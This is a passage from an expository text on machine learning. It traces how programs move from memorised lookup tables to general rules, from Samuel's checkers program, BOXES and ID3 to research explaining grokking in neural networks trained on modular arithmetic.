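Merging positions by symmetry is a safe form of grouping because the rules of the game guarantee that the merged positions have the same value. But it could shorten Samuel's table by a factor of eight at most. To save more, the program had to group positions that weren't guaranteed to have the same value.

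### Sixteen features and a weighted sum

Samuel's second version kept no positions from one game to the next. It scored each position with a formula,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆,

where each f is a feature of the position, each w is a weight the program had learned, and a separate term counted the pieces. Any two positions with the same feature values got the same score, so the formula sorted positions into groups. It could also score a combination of values that had never come up.

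The program adjusted the weights by comparing two scores for nearly the same point in the game, one from the formula and one from looking ahead. If looking ahead gave the higher score, the formula had probably scored the position too low, and the features that had raised its score needed more weight. The program kept a running record of how well each feature's sign agreed with these corrections and set the weights from that record.

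Samuel noticed that, under this procedure, a formula could match its own look-ahead perfectly by using only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by fixing the weight on piece advantage himself, which tied the score to winning.

The program practiced by playing against itself. One player, Alpha, changed its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same formula for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over its formula. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of what was probably a dead end. The program also chose which 16 of the 38 features Samuel had supplied to use at a time. A feature that repeatedly agreed least with the corrections went to the back of the queue of inactive features.

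After 28 games of this, the program was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Its strengths were almost the reverse of the first version's. It played a good midgame, but its openings were weak, and it still had not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel concluded that rote learning helps most when the results of a move are long delayed or the technique is highly specialised, and that generalising helps most when there are a great many possible situations and results come quickly.

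Samuel also noted that the second method's memory requirements were modest and "remain fixed with time". To escape a lookup table, a program must keep improving after its length levels off. This program's length had levelled off, but so had its ability. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II-Recent Progress* (1967), Samuel wrote that the formula had learned faster than the table but soon reached a plateau because the list of features people had given it was not good enough.

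Part of the trouble was the weighted sum, which cannot express that one feature matters only when another is present. Samuel had tried adding terms for pairs of features, such as "the first is high and the second is low". With four terms per pair, 27 features would have needed 1,404 such terms, so the program could try only a few at a time. He later turned to "signature tables", which are small lookup tables whose inputs are features. One version split 27 features into nine sets of three. The features in each set could take seven, five and three values, so each table had 105 rows and all nine had 945. A single table for all 27 features would have needed about 1.6 × 10^18 rows. Further tables then combined the outputs of the first nine.

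Signature tables improved the program's play, but it still could not beat the best human players. W. F. Hellman, the world champion, had won all four of his games against it by mail in 1965. The first defect on Samuel's 1967 list was that the program had no way to generate new features, and he reported no progress on it.

### One answer for each group

Samuel's choice of features decided which positions the program would treat alike. With clustering, a program forms its groups from the examples instead. In the most common method, k-means, someone chooses the number of groups, k, and the program picks k starting points as centres. It assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the examples assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the examples and their centres, so the process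 always stops, but bad starting points can produce poor groups.

The readings 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 can be grouped with k = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, only the reading 1 belongs to the first centre, and the second centre moves to 7.6, the average of the other five. The readings 2 and 3 are now nearer to the first centre, so they join its group. The averages become 2 and 11, and another round changes nothing.

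To use the groups in place of a table, the program stores one answer for each, such as the commonest answer among its examples or their average. It answers a new input by finding the nearest centre and returning that group's answer. Engineers who compress sound and images call this vector quantisation, and they call the list of centres a codebook. If an input consists of d numbers of p bits each and an answer takes m bits, the whole thing needs

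k × (d × p + m) bits,

plus a short program that measures distances. A small colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers of 8 bits. A thousand groups of such photographs, each with a 4-bit answer, take about 25 million bits, or three megabytes, while a complete table would have 2^24,576 rows.

Grouping works well when the right answer is nearly constant across each group. Suppose the right answer is a number that changes by at most s for each unit of distance between inputs, and every input is within a distance r of its group's centre. If each group stores the right answer for its centre, no answer will be off by more than s × r.

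Halving the possible error means halving r. If each input has d numbers and the inputs fill the whole space, this takes about 2^d times as many groups, which is twice as many for one number and 1,024 times as many for ten. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Learning* (2022) describes the same difficulty, known as the curse of dimensionality, for methods that average the answers of the nearest stored examples. The number of examples these methods need for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A learner can avoid this growth only by assuming that the function has further structure.

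A program that groups pairs of numbers by distance could add them approximately, because nearby pairs have nearby sums. A few thousand groups could give roughly correct sums for many millions of pairs. To get every sum exactly right, however, the program could never put a pair in the same group as its neighbour, because adding one to either number changes the sum. The program's length would stay fixed as the numbers grew, but it would put any pair larger than those in its examples into the nearest group and return a sum that was much too small.

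### Balancing a pole with boxes

Michie had begun with a machine that did almost no grouping. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* describes this machine, MENACE, a collection of matchboxes that learned noughts and crosses. It had one box for each of the 287 positions that the opening player can meet, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. Each box contained coloured beads, with a colour for each possible move. The operator shook the box for the current position, tilted it, and played the move whose bead came to the front. After a loss, the operator removed the chosen bead from each box used in the game. After a draw, the operator added one extra bead of the chosen colour to each of those boxes, and after a win, three. Michie pointed out that such a device works only if there are few enough decisions to list individually.

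In 1968 Michie and R. A. Chambers applied the idea to a problem where no such list is possible. A pole is hinged to a cart on a short track, and a program has to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right. The program receives the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and the rate at which that angle is changing. All four vary continuously, so exact states almost never recur. Michie and Chambers divided each reading into a few ranges and treated every combination of ranges as one box. For each box, the program recorded how long the pole had stayed up after a push left and after a push right, and used these records to choose the next push. They called the program BOXES. The University of New South Wales' *BOXES* page describes it as one of the first examples of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its actions.

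Dividing each of the four readings into three ranges gives 81 boxes, and dividing each into ten gives 10,000. Both numbers are manageable, but ten readings with ten ranges each would need ten billion boxes.

The method works for balancing the pole because the right push is usually the same throughout a box. If the pole is falling to the right, the cart should go right, whether the pole leans by three degrees or four. The choice of readings matters more than exactly where they are divided into ranges. If the program had received the angle but not its rate of change, one box would have contained both poles that were falling over and poles that were swinging back up. No single push is right for both, and dividing the angle into finer ranges would not have helped. Michie and Chambers knew enough physics to supply the right four readings.

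### Parity, where every neighbour is wrong

A string of bits has parity 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and parity 0 otherwise. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so every string has the opposite parity to all its nearest neighbours.

Suppose a program has stored the parity of 1,023 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings and has to predict the last one. The ten strings most similar to it are all in the table, and all ten have the opposite parity, so a program that copies the nearest example will be wrong whichever string is missing. Grouping the strings into boxes, each of which fixes some of the bits and stores one answer, also fails. Any box that leaves at least one bit free contains equally many odd and even strings, so its answer is right for only half of them. The only boxes that are always right contain a single string each, and a set of those is the same as a lookup table.

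The same problem affects a large family of more sophisticated learners called kernel methods, which answer a new input with a weighted sum of its similarities to the stored examples. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) gives a bound for kernels that are rotation-invariant, meaning that turning all the inputs together does not change their similarities. To learn the parity of d bits with a mean squared error below ε, such a method needs at least

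2^(d−1) × (1 − √ε)

examples. For 30 bits and ε = 0.01, that is about 483 million. The paper credits Bengio and colleagues with an earlier result of this kind, from 2006, for the most popular measure of similarity.

Someone who knew the answer was parity could design a similarity measure for it, such as one that counts two strings as alike if both have an odd number of 1s or both have an even number. But the learner may not know which bits matter, and there are 2^d parity functions of d bits, one for each subset of the bits that could count. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) shows that any kernel method, whichever kernel it uses, needs at least (1 − ε) × 2^d examples to guarantee an expected error of ε on all of them. For small errors, it therefore needs nearly as many examples as the table has rows.

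Yet parity has a very short rule. A program can read the bits one at a time and flip its answer at each 1, and the same few instructions work for strings of any length. A program can also learn which bits count from a handful of examples if it treats them as equations. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ each be 1 if the corresponding bit counts and 0 if it does not. From the string 110 with the answer 1, the program learns that c₁ + c₂ is odd. From 111 with the answer 0, it learns that c₁ + c₂ + c₃ is even, so c₃ must be 1. From 011 with the answer 1, it learns that c₂ + c₃ is odd, so c₂ is 0 and c₁ is 1, which determines all eight rows of the table.

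The standard algorithm for learning parity functions, according to *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, uses Gaussian elimination. This is the school method for solving simultaneous equations, except that it only tracks whether each sum is odd or even. For 30 bits, a little over 30 random examples are usually enough to learn the function.

The method is fragile because a single wrong answer among the examples can spoil the equations. Zhao notes that the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm can learn parity from noisy answers in less than exponential time, though it is still far slower than elimination on clean examples. Zhao also explains that averaging over many examples removes the information the learner needs from each one, so a learner that sees only averages must either ask for exponentially many of them or have them to exponentially fine precision.

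A learner can do well on parity without having the equations built in. *TabPFN* is a neural network trained in advance on many artificial tables to fill in the missing column of a new one. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025), its second version received 127 rows of the ten-bit parity table, about 12% of the total, and predicted the answers with over 99% accuracy. Elimination would have needed only about a dozen rows, but the result shows that a general-purpose learner can acquire a bias from earlier training that works far better on parity than closeness does.

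### Quinlan's chess endgame

Parity is an artificial problem, but chess is somewhat similar, since moving one piece by one square can turn a win into a loss. In the late 1970s Michie challenged Ross Quinlan, an Australian computer scientist, to find rules for an endgame with king and rook against king and knight. Quinlan's program had to decide whether the side with the knight would lose within two plies (a ply is one player's move). A computer could work out the correct answer for each of the 1.8 million positions by searching.

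Quinlan described each position by the answers to 23 yes-or-no questions, called attributes, about relations between the pieces, rather than by where the pieces stood. These questions allow 2^23, or about 8.4 million, different descriptions, but the 1.8 million positions produced only 428, an average of about 4,200 positions per description. No description covered both lost and safe positions, so a table with 428 rows would already have classified every position correctly.

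His program, ID3, then turned the descriptions into a decision tree, which asks one question at a time and uses each answer to choose the next question, until it reaches a verdict. To build a tree, ID3 first picks the question that most reduces the uncertainty about the verdict, divides the examples by their answers to it, and repeats the process on each part. It measures uncertainty by entropy. If a fraction p of the examples are lost, their entropy is

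H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

Suppose there are 16 examples, eight lost and eight safe, so H = 1. One question splits them into two groups, one with seven lost and one safe, the other with one lost and seven safe. Each group has an entropy of about 0.54, so the information gain is 0.46 bits. Another question leaves four lost and four safe on each side, so its gain is zero. ID3 uses the first question because its gain is higher.

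The tree for the endgame had 83 nodes, and it classified every position correctly. Quinlan measured it against looking up the answer in a stored table:

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up in the table | 1.12 milliseconds | 67.7 thousand words |
| Decision tree | 0.96 milliseconds | 2.5 thousand words |

The tree needed about a twenty-seventh of the memory, and it was also 14% faster, so saving memory cost no speed here.

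ID3 could not have done this for a problem like parity using only the raw bits. No single bit gives any information about a string's parity, so testing any one bit has zero information gain, and ID3 has no basis for choosing among them. Any correct tree must test every bit on every path, so for d bits it has 2^d leaves, as many as the table has rows. If the inputs include an attribute for whether the number of ones is odd, the tree needs only one test.

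For the endgame, Quinlan had to find the attributes himself. Finding them for a harder version, which looked three plies ahead, took about two man-months. Once the computer had a good set of attributes, it could build a tree quickly. But when two positions with different verdicts had the same attribute values, no tree could separate them, and a person had to think of another attribute.

### Compression or induction?

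Quinlan remarked that working from a complete table may be compression rather than induction. If the program has already seen every position, it can't be tested on unseen ones, and an exact tree only stores known answers in less space.

This is true of the finished tree, but ID3 could first build a tree from a sample of the positions, called a window, and test it on the rest. If the tree misclassified any, ID3 added some of those positions to the window and built a new tree. When a tree from a small window got most of the remaining positions right, it was generalising, because it was built without them.

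The Occam bound estimates how many examples would have been enough. A tree with 83 nodes has 41 questions and 42 verdicts. Naming one of 23 attributes takes about 4.5 bits, marking each node as a question or a verdict takes one bit, and each verdict takes one more, for a total of about 310 bits. By this bound, about 22,000 random positions, or 1.2% of the total, are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence. A program could therefore have learned a nearly perfect tree without the complete table.

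But the bound assumes that the language was chosen in advance, and here the language is the list of attributes. A person who keeps adding attributes until the clashes in a complete table disappear has used all 1.8 million answers to choose the language. The short tree then succeeds partly because of information that the 310 bits do not count, so Quinlan's worry applies more to the attributes than to the tree. His attributes were sensible statements about chess, and many of them would probably be useful in other endgames, but the measurements do not test that.

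### Who finds the features?

In all of these cases, grouping worked when someone had found a way to describe the inputs so that those with the same answer looked alike. People supplied Samuel's list of features, the four readings for the pole and Quinlan's 23 attributes. The set of features a program uses to describe its inputs is called its representation. Grouping can replace the table once there is a good representation, so the hard part becomes finding one.

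Michie had called the choice of representation crucial in 1973, and one of his examples was a puzzle by the computer scientist John McCarthy. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners of a chessboard are removed. A program that tries arrangements one by one will have too many to get through, and a larger board has even more. But the two missing squares have the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible on a board of any even size. The statement of the puzzle doesn't mention colour, but a solver who thinks of it has almost nothing left to compute.

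Michie's other example was Nim, in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The known winning rule is a form of parity. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, one below the other, and counts the 1s in each column. A player who leaves an even number in every column can always win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, written 011, 100 and 101, only the middle column is odd, and taking two counters from the first pile makes all three even. Grouping positions by the sizes of their piles would mix winning and losing positions together everywhere. In binary, the rule takes a few lines and covers any number of piles of any size. Michie observed that nobody had yet devised a program that could invent such a representation.

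Current systems learn much of their representation from data. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for controlling simulated robots that resembles BOXES in some ways. A neural network called an encoder converts the robot's readings into pairs of numbers. The program squashes each number into a fixed range and rounds it, the first to one of five values and the second to one of three, so every pair falls into one of 15 cells. The cells stay fixed, but training adjusts the encoder, which changes the cells that a given set of readings falls into.

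Training rewards the whole system for predicting the next cells and the robot's reward from the current cells and the robot's action. It does not reward the encoder for grouping similar readings, so states that lead to the same results can share cells even if their readings differ. Rounding would normally block this kind of training, because a small change in a number usually leaves its rounded value the same, which gives no indication of which way to adjust the network. Scannell and colleagues use the standard trick of rounding the numbers when making predictions but computing the adjustments as if no rounding had taken place. Their system performed competitively with leading methods on simulated walking and object-handling tasks.

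Even ten pairs of numbers allow 15^10, or about 577 billion, combinations of cells, so a table with a record for each combination, as in BOXES, would be far too long. Other networks compute the next action from the cells. The encoder now chooses the features, but it and these networks together have millions of adjustable numbers, enough to hold many memorised cases as well as a rule.

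## How can a neural network go from memorising examples to computing a rule?

Researchers studying how a network moves from storing answers to computing them need a task for which they know both the complete table of answers and the rule. Most use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

For a question with 113 possible answers, a neural network uses its parameters to compute a score for each answer, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Its error on one example, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls.

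Training starts from random parameters. At each step, the training program computes whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the average loss on some of the examples, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This is called gradient descent, and one pass through all the training examples is called an epoch. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. A parameter then stays large only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the shrinking.

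This procedure does not use unseen inputs. A network that stores every training answer and one that computes the rule can both reach a training loss close to zero.

### Half a table of unfamiliar symbols

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of such tables. One task was division modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 2 × 49 = 98 counts as 1, and therefore 1 ÷ 2 = 49. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no digits and no indication that 5 comes after 4. It could learn about a symbol only from the equations in which the symbol appeared.

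Trained on half of the table, the network got nearly all of those equations right in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed around chance until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed jump grokking. They left out weight decay in this run to show how late the jump can come.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For a task about rearrangements of five objects, the network needed about a quarter to a third of the table. In that range, cutting the training data by 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose roughly together. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most other changes to the training.

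What counts as a simple rule depends on the learner, as with the choice between a straight line and a cubic. The operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 takes one line to write down, but the network only memorised the equations it was trained on and never generalised within the allowed training time, even with 95% of the table. It did learn a rule that seems more awkward to us, which divides if y is odd and subtracts if y is even.

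### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks computes after it has generalised. They studied a one-layer transformer that they had trained to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The method is easiest to see on a circle with 113 evenly spaced points. Adding 100 and 20 means starting at zero, turning through 100/113 of a circle, and then turning through another 20/113. The total is one full turn plus 7/113 of another, which lands on 7, the correct answer. A full turn ends where it began, so the method needs no separate step to subtract 113.

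The network stores each number as coordinates on the circle, meaning the cosine and sine of its angle. It also uses several circles. On circle k, neighbouring numbers are k/113 of a turn apart, so a number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The computation has three steps:

1. The first layer looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle of the network combines them with the school formulas for adding angles, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
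3. The last layer gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which it gets from a weighted sum of the two results of step 2. This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

One circle would work in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the correct answer, so a small error could put the wrong answer ahead. This network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on the others. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

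Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the network's scores made the loss much worse. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly worsening the predictions. When they removed the ten corresponding directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) from the last layer's input, the network did worse than guessing.

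The network learned to use circles through gradient descent, without being told about them, starting from random coordinates for 113 meaningless symbols. In Samuel's checkers program and Quinlan's chess endgame, people had to find the features that made the problem easy. Power and colleagues had already seen hints of the circles in some of their trained networks, where the symbols for modular addition lay on a ring.

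The same trick works for multiplication. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except zero is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 4, write them as 3² and 3⁴ and add the exponents. The result is 3⁶, or 1, which is right because 8 is one more than 7. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a transformer that learns modular multiplication reduces it to addition on a circle in much the same way. Earlier researchers found the network's workings messy because they looked for circles with the numbers in their ordinary order.

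The network still stores some data when it uses circles. Its first step is to look up ten coordinates for each of the 113 numbers, so it stores 1,130 values in place of 12,769 answers. For a clock twice the size, a complete table would have four times as many entries, while the list of coordinates would only double if five circles were still enough. A network that has learned sums modulo 113 has no coordinates for a 114th symbol and needs more training to get them. It has generalised only within a fixed table, whereas Levesque's pamphlet can go further with one extra page.

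### What happens during the delay

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for early signs of it during training. They measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples with those frequencies removed.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training examples without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its performance on those examples depended increasingly on the frequencies, though its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. It did not learn to answer the unseen pairs correctly until epochs 9,400 to 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. So the rule had formed well before the jump in accuracy. Presumably the memorised answers had been adding wrong scores on unseen pairs, and these had outweighed the rule's correct ones.

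A program's accuracy on unseen cases can stay flat for thousands of epochs while a rule is forming inside it, so flat accuracy doesn't show that the program is only memorising. But the two measurements require knowledge of the finished algorithm, so nobody could have used them to predict the rule in advance.

### Why training gives up a table that works

By the end of the first phase, the network already answers every training example correctly. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer a reason why it would still change. They define a "circuit" as any mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into scores, and suppose that the network contains one circuit that memorises the examples and another that computes the rule.

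When every answer is right, the loss can still fall if the network becomes more confident, which takes larger scores and therefore larger parameters. Weight decay pushes the parameters towards zero. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from small parameters. When two circuits give the same answers, training can lower the sum of the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and letting the other shrink.

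Memorising gets less efficient as the training set grows, because each new example needs its own adjustment. The rule already gives the right answer for a new example, so its efficiency stays the same. Memorising is more efficient for a handful of examples and the rule is more efficient for many, so there must be a critical dataset size in between at which the two are equally efficient. This is the same trade-off as in the minimum description length principle, except that Varma and colleagues measure efficiency by the size of the parameters instead of by the number of bits.

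Efficiency explains why the rule replaces memorisation, but explaining the delay also requires assuming that the rule is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a toy model by varying the efficiency and learning speed of the memorising circuit and the rule circuit. When the rule was more efficient but slower to learn, the model grokked. When the rule was less efficient than memorising, it never took over. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the model generalised without a delay.

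They then tested the account on real networks that add modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels to isolate memorising, and others on large datasets to isolate the rule. From the second group, they kept only the networks whose scores came almost entirely from the circles. As predicted, as the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores, but the rule-following networks did not.

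They also predicted, more surprisingly, that grokking should be reversible. If a network has learned the rule and then continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than the rule again, and the network should go back to it. They trained networks on the full table until their accuracy was perfect, then continued with only part of the table. Below a certain size, accuracy on the omitted pairs fell sharply from near perfect to near zero, which they call ungrokking. Networks often forget an old task when they train on a new one, but these networks forgot while training only on examples they had already seen. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy, which also fits the account, since weight decay affects both circuits alike.

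They also thought that a network trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits and get only some of the unseen pairs right, an outcome called semi-grokking. It is hard to produce, because networks take extremely long to grok on so little data and the critical size varies from run to run. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended up with clearly intermediate accuracy on the unseen pairs, including one that levelled off at 83%. The theory allowed semi-grokking but did not require it, so this result is weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking.

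A self-improving program that has learned a rule from varied experience and then practises on a few familiar cases could ungrok, going back to a lookup table of those cases, at least if its training shrinks parameters in this way.

In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) tested 384 combinations of settings to measure how much each setting matters, using simpler networks without a transformer's attention layers. Doubling the training data made the networks generalise about four times sooner, while doubling their width made them generalise only about 1.2 times sooner. With weight decay at 1.0 or above, nearly all of them grokked. At 0.1, fewer than 60% did within the 150,000 steps allowed. Kataria also tracked the overall size of the parameters in 14 runs with a clear delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, it shrank before the network generalised,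 to a median of 42% of what it had been when the network finished memorising. This is what we would expect if a circuit that needs smaller parameters were replacing one that needs larger ones.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the account doesn't fully explain why networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' million-step run. They suspect that gradient descent alone also tends towards efficient solutions, though more weakly, and they regard efficiency as at least part of the explanation.

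### A race between memorising and generalising

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether a network memorises first whenever it is big enough to do so, and found that it does not always.

They first had to measure how much a network can store, so they trained small transformers on random labels, which no rule can compress, and counted how many bits of the labels each network could reproduce. The maximum rose by about 0.785 bits for each additional parameter. Each parameter takes up 32 bits of memory, so by this measure only about a fortieth of that space holds labels the network can reproduce.

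Their main task was division modulo a prime p, with half of the table for training. For p = 113, there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 valid pairs, since nothing can be divided by zero, and half of them is 6,328. The network chooses each answer from 115 symbols, the 113 numbers plus the division and equals signs. An arbitrary answer therefore takes log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits, and all the labels together take

6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits.

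Dividing by 0.785 gives about 55,000 parameters, the smallest network that should be able to memorise the training set.

For several primes, including 113, networks slightly too small to hold the table still got nearly everything right, on both seen and unseen pairs, so they must have found something shorter. Somewhat larger networks, which could hold the table, also generalised without delay. Grokking began only at still larger sizes.

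Song and Ye explain this by comparing two times. The memorising time is the number of epochs a network takes to fit a random dataset with the same number of bits as the real one. The generalising time is the number of epochs it takes to get 99% of the unseen pairs right on the real task. The network groks if the memorising time is shorter, but if the generalising time is shorter, it never has a period in which it has only memorised.

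The memorising time depends mainly on how full the network would be. If f is the share of its capacity that the labels would take up, P the number of parameters and p the prime, their measurements roughly fit these formulas:

memorising time ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

generalising time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

For p = 113, they give the following times.

| Parameters | Share of capacity filled | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
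|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 37% | 880 | 170 |
| 250,000 | 22% | 90 | 95 |
| 500,000 | 11% | 16 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 6% | 7 | 21 |

Small networks are slow both to memorise the examples and to learn the rule, but especially to memorise, because they have little spare capacity for storing the labels. The two take equally long at around 250,000 parameters, more than four times the size at which memorising becomes possible.

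Song and Ye compared the measured crossing points for ten primes between 97 and 139 with the network sizes at which grokking began. They counted grokking as having begun when all ten runs of a network showed a delay, even of one epoch. The two sizes were almost perfectly correlated, but grokking began about 32% below the crossing. A network with about 138,000 parameters showed a delay for p = 113 in every run, but the shortest was two epochs, far shorter than the hundreds of thousands of steps that Power and colleagues saw.

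The formulas also predict that generalising should become faster than memorising again in very large networks, because memorising time levels off at about three epochs as a network grows, while generalising time keeps falling. For p = 113, this second crossing should come at about five million parameters, so grokking should occur only in networks sized between the two crossings. A larger prime narrows this range because there are more labels to memorise.

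To find where the range disappears, set the two times equal and take logarithms. With x = 15.5f, this gives

x − 1.11 ln x = R(p),

where R(p) collects everything that depends only on the prime. The left side is never less than about 0.99, and R(p) falls as p grows. It reaches that minimum at p ≈ 167.89, with a 95% interval of 149 to 193. For larger primes the equation has no solution, so no network of any size should grok consistently.

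They tested the formulas on primes they had not used to derive them. The range did narrow, and at 193, 197 and 199 none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. But there were five exceptions above the predicted limit, at 173, 181 and 191. Some individual runs also still grokked, even at 199, where 30 of 190 runs had a delay, 157 had none and three were unresolved. The trend supports the idea of a race, but the exact limit is not reliable.

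There are other reasons for caution. The experiment covered only ten primes, and the gap between the crossing and the start of grokking changed with the training settings. Tests with deeper networks and different starting values were inconclusive. A network may also memorise some examples while learning to generalise, so the second time doesn't measure generalisation alone. Kataria found that size had a much weaker effect on the generalising time in a different kind of network. It would be unwise to apply the numbers to other systems.

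Still, the result means we shouldn't expect a network to build a lookup table just because it has room for one. With more examples, a rule can be faster to learn than a table and take less capacity to store.

### Barriers or slow drift?

Two groups of physicists explain the delay without relying on competing circuits. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) compares a network to a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside. The ball has to get over a ridge to reach a lower valley nearby. Physicists call the hollow a metastable state. Gradient descent usually computes each step from a random batch of examples, so its steps are noisy, and eventually a run of lucky steps carries the network over the ridge.

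The researchers studied networks simple enough to locate the hollows exactly, with 170 parameters and only linear operations. From a random start, a network learned both of the task's features in about 10 epochs. When they started it in a hollow where it had learned only one, it stayed for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. By a law from physics, the logarithm of the waiting time for such an escape rises in proportion to the height of the barrier divided by the noise. Here the noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. When they varied the learning rate, the waiting times followed the law closely.

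In another experiment, the networks were trained on only 25 examples. The error on new data stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs, then dropped towards it. These networks could not have memorised the examples, because the linear formula they compute is too simple to reproduce the random noise in the data. Performance on new data can therefore improve late in training even if the network never stored a table of examples.

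But this doesn't show that the transformers were stuck in the same way. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, which removes the batch noise that is supposed to carry a network over the ridge, but their network still grokked. Ersoy and Wiesner themselves suggest that the name "grokking" may cover several processes.

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no barrier separates memorising from generalising. It builds on a 2025 study by some of the same researchers, which estimated how many parameter settings give each combination of training loss and test accuracy. That study found far more settings that generalise than settings that only memorise, and no barrier between them. On this view, a network that wandered at random among the settings that fit its examples would end up generalising, because most of them do. Generalisation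 is delayed because, once the network fits the training data, the loss is so low that gradient descent barely changes the parameters. Glass behaves similarly when it cools too fast for its molecules to settle into their most stable arrangement.

Chan and colleagues measured this slowdown in a small transformer that learned x² + y modulo 67. The distance its parameters moved in 20 epochs fell to about a hundredth of its initial value once the network had memorised the examples, and to about a ten-thousandth by the end of training. Whenever the parameters' path became too straight, the researchers swapped a random 1% of the parameters within a layer, rejecting any swap that raised the loss too much. This substantially shortened the delay between memorising the examples and learning the rule. Adding large random noise had a similar effect.

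The two physical accounts contradict each other about the barrier if they are meant to cover the same networks. The counting account fits fairly well with the accounts based on efficiency and description length. If a kind of solution takes up a large share of all possible settings, specifying one takes few bits, and a random search finds one sooner. Large parameters may be one sign of a solution that has to be set up very precisely. But none of these studies derives one account from another, and the swapping experiment shows only that the network was moving too slowly. It doesn't show why.

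### Skipping the memorising

Several results show that a network doesn't have to memorise examples before it finds a rule, so a self-improving program need not always build a table first. Song and Ye's smaller networks generalised immediately, and Nanda and colleagues saw no gap between seen and unseen pairs when they supplied enough data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated grokking, the delay between memorising and generalising, on arithmetic tasks. They trace the delay to a mismatch in how training and test losses vary with the overall size of the parameters.

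The most direct evidence comes from Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*. They studied tasks like modular addition, whose tables have a regular symmetry, and used that symmetry to calculate in advance which small part of the space of possible representations a network would need. An ordinary network took 64,050 steps to generalise. A network restricted to the calculated part took 150, and generalised before it had fitted all of its training examples. When they blocked that part instead, accuracy levelled off at a limit they had also calculated in advance. They conclude that the delay before generalisation is the time training takes to find the right representation.

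On this task, having the right features in advance made learning about 400 times faster. But Jeong and colleagues could calculate those features only because they knew the task's symmetry, much as Michie and Chambers knew the physics of a falling pole. A program facing an unfamiliar problem would have to search for useful features itself. The ordinary network did this without help, but it took 64,050 steps on a problem with a very simple answer.

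### From clock arithmetic to larger tasks

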